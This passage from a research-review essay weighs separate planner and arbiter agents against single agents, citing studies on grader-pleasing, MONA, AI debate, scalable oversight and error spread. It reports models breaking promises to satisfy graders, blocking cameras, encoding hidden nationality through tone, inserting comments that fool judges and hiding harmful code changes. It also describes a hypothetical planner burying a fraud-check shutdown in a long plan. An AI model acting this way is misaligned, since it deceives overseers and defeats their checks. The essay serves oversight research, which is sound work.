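They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

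The researchers also looked at harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

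The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on some evaluations. It also concerns graders in training, not arbiters in a scaffold. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed model as a kind of grader, and a planner could plausibly treat an arbiter the same way. Replacing the arbiter then wouldn't solve the problem, because the planner would aim for the new arbiter's approval. Such a planner would drop an open proposal to switch off the fraud check if it expected a refusal, but it would have a reason to put the same change in step fourteen of a long plan.

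### Rewarding a step before its results are known

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method that removes part of this incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for later rewards, so a model can learn to take it because it makes a later evaluation easier to cheat. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the step will be. The model can still learn long-term plans, but only insofar as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

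Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that even a bad program could pass. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it had not written.
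- **Deciding on loans.** The same type of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the model's decisions.
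- **Moving blocks.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it recorded this. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two blocks for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The overseer's judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the first step. The cheating returned because the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its text.

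This limits how the shop can use its records of what each plan achieved. If the developer trains the planner on the measured reduction in failed payments, the planner can learn to change the figure, for example by having failed payments recorded as cancelled orders. It would be safer to use the results to check the arbiter's judgement, and to train the planner only on approvals given before a plan is carried out.

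MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. A planner can still learn to write a proposal that misleads the arbiter, as long as the deception doesn't depend on a later step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the arbiter approves all twenty steps of the rewrite at once, the whole plan counts as one step, and MONA gives the planner no reason to leave out step fourteen.

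The method also reduces performance, because the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

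## The view that one agent should both plan and choose

Even a planner with no aims of its own has to explain its proposal to an arbiter that did none of the work behind it. The planner that suggests retrying declined cards may have read thousands of lines of payment code and a month of logs, while the arbiter reads only a one-paragraph summary. Some developers conclude that the agent that did the reading should also choose.

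### What a handover loses

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example in which the agents' estimates leave out all the useful information. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. An arbiter that receives only these estimates learns nothing, although the two facts together settle the question. The same could happen in the shop if one subagent knows that a retry needs the customer's card number and another knows that the shop doesn't keep card numbers, because neither has a reason to give the retry plan a low score.

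In a larger version of the connector task, the best formula for combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model given the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Combining estimates worked when each agent's evidence bore on the answer separately, as with three sensors monitoring one machine. An arbiter can therefore rely on critics' scores when each objection stands alone, but not when the problem lies in a combination of facts.

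Letting the arbiter ask questions can help. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of yes-or-no service decisions and another the error code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code sent it first, but only 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. For manuals of up to 64 entries, sending the code first had no advantage if the other agent sent the whole manual in a compact encoding. However, an arbiter can receive every relevant fact and still fail to use it. With 1,024 entries, the encoded manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model got 3 of 25 answers wrong until it had more room to reason.

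*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises two studies that suggest this second problem may be the bigger one. In 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks, annotators attributed only 0.85% of failures to an agent withholding information. In Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments, agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it. This weakens the case for a single agent, which would have to combine the same facts. The 0.85% is probably an undercount, though, because an annotator is unlikely to notice a missing detail if no agent in the trace recognised its importance.

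### Cognition changes its mind, partly

The best-known case against dividing the work is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025) by Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Cognition / Devin* summarises it. Yan argues that agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages. He also argues that every action carries implicit decisions, which conflict if separate agents make them.

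His example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one subagent builds the background and another builds the bird, each knowing only its own part, the pieces may not fit together. Giving both the full task doesn't solve this, because neither can see what the other is doing. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

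Yan also describes older coding tools in which a large model decided on an edit and a small one applied it. In a passage that *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes, he says the small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, and that a single model now usually both decides on the edit and applies it.

Both examples are about dividing up the work. The Flappy Bird subagents make decisions without proposing them to anyone, like the shop worker that started storing card numbers. An arbiter that chose between two complete plans for the game would not cause that mismatch. But the advice about traces applies directly to the arbiter, since a finished plan seldom records what the planner tried and ruled out.

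Full traces soon become too long to read. For long tasks, Yan suggested using a separate model to compress the history, and Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, replied that adding such a model already makes the system multi-agent. The reply matters because the model that writes the summary controls what information the decision-maker gets, much as a planner controls what an arbiter can choose.

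Yan limited his verdict to the time, saying that collaborating agents were fragile "in 2025", as Floyd quotes him in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. He revised his position in April 2026 in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition summarizes the new position on its blog as "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can advise but only one makes the changes.

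ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three arrangements that Cognition now uses. In the first, a review agent checks the coding agent's work and finds about two bugs in each set of proposed changes, 58% of them severe. In the second, a small, fast model calls a larger one for help with hard questions. The third is the hardest to reconcile with the 2025 essay, because a manager agent splits large tasks between other agents.

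In the first two arrangements, other agents criticise and suggest, and the coding agent decides how to respond, which is close to having an arbiter. The remaining disagreement is whether the deciding component should also write the plans and the code. Cognition's bug counts can't resolve this because they don't show what would have happened if a separate component had decided which changes to accept.

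### The delegation theorem

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, turn the worry about handovers into a theorem. Let *E* be all the information that enters the system from outside, including the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of every agent's tool calls. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *A* the system's final action and ℓ(*A*, *Y*) the loss from taking that action. *V*(*E*) is the lowest average loss that any decision rule based on *E* can achieve. Then, for any network of agents in which messages never travel in a circle,

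average of ℓ(*A*, *Y*) ≥ *V*(*E*)

The network's action depends only on *E* and on random choices that carry no further information about *Y*. A central decision-maker that has *E* could simulate every agent and message and then take the same action, so its best rule must do at least as well as the network.

The comparison rests on four conditions:

- The central decision-maker sees everything that any of the agents sees.
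- It makes the best possible use of that information.
- No outside information reaches the network that the central decision-maker lacks.
- The same loss function applies to both designs.

The ban on circular messages matters less, because one can write out a fixed number of rounds of discussion as one long chain.

In practice, context limits break the first two conditions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The code, logs and documents behind three proposals may not fit, and models often overlook things in long texts that do. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves nearly the same theorem but calls it a sanity check, because hierarchies are needed only when some constraint makes full centralisation impossible or too expensive. It treats the context window as the main constraint of this kind. Economists reached a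 similar result for firms. According to *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, delegation at best equals central decision-making, and often does worse, unless contracts can cover only a limited number of contingencies. In that case, delegating gives up some control but lets decisions reflect what a manager knows.

The second condition can fail even when everything fits. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) gave a central agent a perfect merger of several agents' observations. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, this agent did unexpectedly badly compared with agents that saw only part of this information but discussed it.

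Ao and colleagues prove that an extra signal can lower the best achievable loss if it provides new information about the answer, but a critic that only rereads the same text can't. Testing each proposal on a copy of the payment database would provide new information. A single agent could run the same tests, though, so this is an argument for testing rather than for splitting the roles.

The paper also quantifies what a summary loses. If all the agents work from the same evidence *B* and the arbiter sees only a message *M*, the loss under a logarithmic score is *I*(*Y*; *B* | *M*), the information about the answer *Y* that is in the evidence but not in the message. In a chain of agents, each handover increases this loss or leaves it unchanged. For example, tests of the payment rewrite might show a 90% chance of success half the time and a 10% chance the other half. An arbiter that sees the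 results can predict the outcome correctly in 90% of cases. If the planner's summary always says "results were mixed", the arbiter is right in only 50% of cases, and all of the roughly 0.53 bits of information from the tests are lost.

Ao and colleagues measured such losses by giving language models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% when it read the questions directly. In the relay version, one copy of the model wrote an analysis without answering, and each later copy saw only the previous copy's message. Accuracy fell to 43.5% with three copies and to 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On 50 of the questions, three copies scored 75.2% when they passed on probabilities and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

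A sensible arbiter would do better than this because it would at least know the question. The shop's arbiter sees both the owner's goal and the proposals.

### Single and multiple agents on equal budgets

Multi-agent systems often use far more computing than the single agents they outperform. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same cap on reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections that require chaining several facts.

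The table gives average accuracy across the models and both collections for the single agent and three of the other designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, workers carry out the steps in order, and another component combines the results. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

| Reasoning budget | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
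|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Of these, the ensemble is the closest to having separate proposers and an arbiter. It is 8.5 percentage points behind the single agent at 1,000 tokens, when each worker gets only a small share of the budget, but less than 1 point behind at 10,000. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, it is slightly ahead at 10,000 tokens, by 71.9% to 69.2%. Separation seems to reduce performance here largely because it divides a small budget between proposers, so a developer with a larger budget may hardly notice the difference.

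There were other exceptions. The single agent did poorly at 100 tokens, but this means little because the models barely reasoned with that budget. Debate beat the standard single agent on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The sequential design clearly beat the single agent with Qwen3 when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put it ahead, which suggests that irrelevant text harms a single agent less than corrupted text does.

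Tran and Kiela compared the two designs' errors on MuSiQue, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 tokens. There were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential design got right. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and often drifted away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of its 72 losses, so using one agent reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it.

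These models date from 2025. In another test, which used several Gemini versions and no token cap, the single agent usually did slightly better than the sequential design. Tran and Kiela also cite a scaling study by Kim and colleagues, now covering 260 configurations, which found that extra agents help less as the underlying model improves.

### Performance when the goal is wrong

Advocates of a separate arbiter can accept all of these results, because each question in the experiments has a correct answer that every component is supposed to find. The arbiter is meant for cases where the planner is pursuing a different goal. Tran and Kiela explicitly leave safety constraints out of scope.

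The theorem has the same gap in its fourth condition. According to the theorem, a central decision-maker with full information can do at least as well on a given loss function. If that function counts failed payments but ignores fraud, full information only makes the agent more confident that it should switch off the fraud check. An arbiter that understands payment software less well but has a better statement of the goal could make the right choice from a two-line summary, provided the summary mentioned the fraud check.

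The other side can answer that when the loss function does count fraud, the theorem applies to the arbiter too. An arbiter can't reject step fourteen of the rewrite if the summary leaves it out, so poor information makes separation less safe as well as less efficient. However, the theorem doesn't count against a separate arbiter that reads the planner's whole trace. If the trace fits in the arbiter's context, this arrangement loses no information and requires only the extra reading.

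Whether splitting the roles is worthwhile depends on quantities that none of these studies measures. As an invented example, suppose that splitting loses 4 good outcomes in every 100 decisions, that adopting a wrong goal does as much harm as losing 10 good outcomes, and that the arbiter catches half of the wrong goals. Splitting is then worthwhile if the planner proposes a wrong goal in more than 0.8% of decisions. Of these quantities, performance tests can measure only the loss of good outcomes.

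### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give both designs the same models, outside information and total computing budget. Ao and colleagues recommend matching the information and the size of the final message, because otherwise a gain from an extra search or a longer transcript can look like a gain from better organisation. The single agent should also have to write down several options before choosing, and have any critic or spending limit that the split design has. Otherwise, the benefits of ordinary supervision would be wrongly attributed to the arbiter.

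Some of the tasks would need to push the planner towards a wrong goal. The instructions could leave out something the owner obviously cares about. For example, "reduce failed payments" doesn't mention fraud. The researchers could also train the planner to favour a particular kind of plan, without telling the arbiter. They would then grade each run on what the owner actually wanted, and record how often the system adopts a wrong goal, how often it rejects a good plan, and how well it performs when nothing is wrong. Repeating the runs while giving the arbiter only scores, then summaries, then full traces would show how much of any difference comes from lost information.

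Planting wrong goals also reduces the number of runs the test needs. If one design adopts a wrong goal in 1% of ordinary runs and the other in 0.5%, researchers need about 4,700 runs of each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every run contains a planted wrong goal and the designs adopt it 20% and 10% of the time, about 200 runs of each are enough.

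## Is it easier to judge proposals than to make them?

An arbiter is often weaker than its proposers. It may be a person with less expertise in payment software than the models they supervise, or a model the developer chose because it was cheaper. Anyone who defends using such an arbiter assumes that judging a proposal takes less ability than producing one. If the two were equally hard, a weak arbiter could only approve whatever looked plausible to it.

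The generation-checking gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to tell whether an answer is good. The gap is very large for computer-checked proofs. Finding a proof may take years, but the checking program only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

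A five-year strategy is almost as hard to judge as to write. Suppose a planner proposes that the shop spend five years moving its customers from cards to bank transfers. To judge this, the owner has to predict what customers, banks and competitors will do, which is most of the work of writing the strategy. Waiting five years won't settle whether the strategy was a good one either, because nobody will see how the shop would have done with a different one.

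*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared how well five models solved programming problems and visual puzzles with how well they judged proposed answers. The models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems and judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Approving every answer would have scored about the same as the solve rate, so the models had some ability to spot errors. But this compares each model with itself, whereas a weak arbiter has to judge proposals from a stronger model.

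### The debate game

AI debate is the cleanest test of this, because two advocates propose and one judge chooses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.
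5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues proposed the game as a training method. The agents would improve by playing against copies of themselves, and could later answer questions without holding a debate.

In the shop, one agent might argue for the rewrite and the other for the retries. The second points out that step fourteen of the rewrite switches off the fraud check. The first replies that the plan switches it on again later, and the second asks which step does so. The owner may not be able to assess a twenty-step software plan, but can check whether it contains that one step. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

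An analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they need, suggests how far a debate could extend a judge's reach. The judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent supplies an answer *x* for *H* to check, they can solve the problems in NP. If a second agent can respond with an objection *y*, the first wins on question *q* only if some answer survives every objection:

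∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement adds another layer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that number is prime.

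The theorem assumes optimal play, in which both agents always find the best move, however much computation it takes. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and may have to count the primes himself to find out. The judge must also answer the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues stress that the theorem is only an analogy, and experiments are needed to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

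*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect few bits of a debate transcript to decide correctly, even for complex problems. This theoretical result is encouraging for busy owners.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest agent can exploit an opponent with limited computing power by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent knows one is false but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments. A planner in the shop could defend the rewrite with two hundred claims about the old code. A critic might be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but the owner would see only that the critic can't name a mistake.

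*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this. One agent, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither agent can locate the flaw, the prover can't reliably find a wrong probability, so the estimator wins on average. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

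In return, the prover's argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims must not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose the rewrite works only if twenty independent claims are all true. If each has a 97% chance of being true, the rewrite has a 54% chance of working. At 94% each, the chance is only 29%. Few people could tell 97% from 94%, so the owner would learn little from an argument like this about whether the rewrite will work.

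The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if their conclusions are true. This is a safe mistake if the alternative is switching off the fraud check, but a harmful one if the shop needs a delicate plan to stay in business. Stability was also hard to define. The original version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects with a new definition.

### One advocate or two

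*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge had not read the story, but software confirmed which of the advocates' quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single advocate responded to questions and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

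| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. This made the model judge more accurate when there were two advocates and less accurate when there was one. The extra persuasiveness helped a lone advocate more when its answer was wrong than when it was right. A developer who rewards planners for winning approval therefore has more reason to worry if each plan reaches the arbiter without an opposing advocate.

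Some of the benefit came from giving judges parts of a story they hadn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the advocates. Two advocates again led to better judgements than one. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the weak judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate.

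Both experiments compare a single proposer (consultancy) with rival proposers (debate). Consultancy resembles *Magentic-UI*, where the user sees one plan from one Orchestrator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is also the usual situation when a person decides whether to accept a model's answer. Debate is closer to Drexler's open agency. The results therefore support asking for rival proposals, but they don't show that the arbiter should be separate from the proposers.

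Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because it makes the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real advocates don't do. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones when it had no opponent. Adding an opponent led them to reject many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

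Whether a separate arbiter is worthwhile depends on how it compares with a proposer that chooses for itself. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model that read the story and answered directly was right 92.5% of the time, while the model judge was right in 75.6% of debates. If the proposer is honest, separation therefore lowers accuracy by about 17 percentage points. If the proposer deliberately gives the wrong answer in a share *q* of cases and otherwise does its best, its accuracy is 0.925(1 − *q*), which falls below 75.6% once *q* exceeds about 18%. The debate figure already allows for dishonesty, because one advocate always argues for the wrong answer.

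With the human judges' 88%, the threshold would be about 5%, though these judges answered a different set of questions. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that all mistakes do equal damage. A goal that a planner chose against the owner's wishes would probably do more damage than an honest error, so separation could be worthwhile at lower rates of dishonesty.

### Scaling laws for oversight

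If proposers improve faster than arbiters, an arrangement that works today may fail later. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different ability play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In debates on three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not win more often. But in a game where one model hid a harmful change in a program and another looked for it, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a change that worked.

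They also estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each oversaw a somewhat stronger model, which then became the next overseer. They set the total gap in ability at 400 Elo points, which means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games, and it fell further for larger gaps. The debate figure is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by choosing between two answers at random.

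### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model propose a solution, a copy of that model agree or disagree as a critic, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a setup in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

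All five stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so the generation-checking gap did not predict where the critic would help. It helped when two other conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The judge gpt-oss-20B, for example, failed the second condition. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A critic can therefore make an arbiter less likely to do its own checking. The first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For the shop, these results suggest getting one independent critique of each plan and requiring the arbiter to test the main objection itself.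 The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because they are based on just five pairings.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single advocate were right about 50% of the time. This is further evidence for giving the judge rival proposals, but 57.6% is still poor for an arbiter and far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

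Results for model judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. An arbiter with a mistaken view of the payment system might similarly treat a debate as confirming that view.

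Other experiments with people cast doubt on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models argued for true and false claims equally persuasively when listeners began with little confidence. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. The least confident arbiters, who most need help, may therefore be the easiest to mislead, at least when only one side is arguing.

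Presentation still affects judges when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

### Training against a weak judge

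Most debate experiments don't train the models to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person provides the rewards. In one version, the model submitted a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the other, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

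Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, it was adding comments that imitated the judge or a critic to about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so the result is good evidence that a weak judge can help train a stronger model, although some of the improvement probably came from ability the model already had.

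The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will learn to fool current judges unless developers restrict the critics. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

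A developer who adds a critic to the shop to protect the arbiter needs to limit the critic too. A word limit is crude, since it may also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle problem. The scaffold could address the invented quotations more directly by checking that each quoted step appears in the plan.

### Discussion or voting

"Multi-agent debate" also refers to a different technique, which aims to make answers more accurate and usually has no judge. Several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, perhaps several times. The system then takes a majority vote. If this technique works well, a panel of arbiters should discuss proposals before deciding on them.

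*Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that the vote accounts for most of the improvement. In its mathematical model, each agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. Hearing another agent's answer adds a ball of that colour. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If the other agents hold the same belief on average, the next answer it hears has a 60% chance of being right, which would raise its belief to 7/11, or 63.6%. It also has a 40% chance of being wrong, which would lower the belief to 6/11, or 54.5%. The expected result is

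0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%

During discussion, agents' beliefs form a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Discussion therefore changes individual agents' beliefs but doesn't, on average, bring them closer to the truth. Voting helps immediately if the agents' errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but discussion could weaken the vote by making those errors more alike.

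Experiments mostly support this. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which multi-agent debate did no better at reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Carro and colleagues combined people's separate judgements by majority vote, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Some of these people also discussed the debate in groups, which barely changed their individual accuracy, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

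The martingale result depends on agents giving every answer equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that discussion can improve beliefs if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. In the urn example, if right answers added two balls and wrong answers one, the expected belief after one answer would rise from 60% to about 62%. More varied initial answers also help, because they make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which discussion beats a majority vote under certain conditions.

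Carro and colleagues' results support the point about variety. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% versus 17.7%). In varied panels of three, they gave up wrong answers more often.

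The urn model also leaves out reasons. Each answer counts as one ball, even if the agent giving it has found something the others missed, such as step fourteen. A sensible compromise would be for members to write down their objections, circulate them without names or verdicts, and then vote in secret.

### Choices with no known answer

All these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy. A choice between goals often has no known answer, either because the answer depends on the future, as with the five-year strategy, or because it depends on what someone wants. For example, it is up to the shop's owner how many honest customers to inconvenience to stop one stolen card, and a more capable planner doesn't know better than the owner.

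The second kind of question may suit a weak arbiter, since the owner is the authority on what the owner wants. But the owner still has to know what each plan would do. A debate could help by separating factual claims, such as how many honest payments the fraud check blocks, from the decision about how much those facts matter. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will expose hidden assumptions in research ideas and long-term plans this way, but they tested only code and puzzles. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that a model judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer.

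One experiment that Elasky and colleagues cite is closer to the arbiter's task. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, erasing their initial lead. The expert judges had therefore overrated the model's proposals in particular, and this became clear only after the ideas were carried out.

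## Do errors stop at the arbiter or spread from it?

Even a good arbiter will sometimes accept a false claim, as the expert judges of research ideas did. A central component can stop other components' errors by not passing them on, but its own errors go to every component it instructs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in teams of AI agents, recorded which agents came to rely on it, and found both effects.

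The researchers added a claim to one agent's standing instructions. It was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as affected if it used the claim, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Two of the frameworks they tested, LangGraph and CrewAI, have an orchestrator as their central agent.

| Framework | Spread from the central agent | Spread from a worker |
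|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

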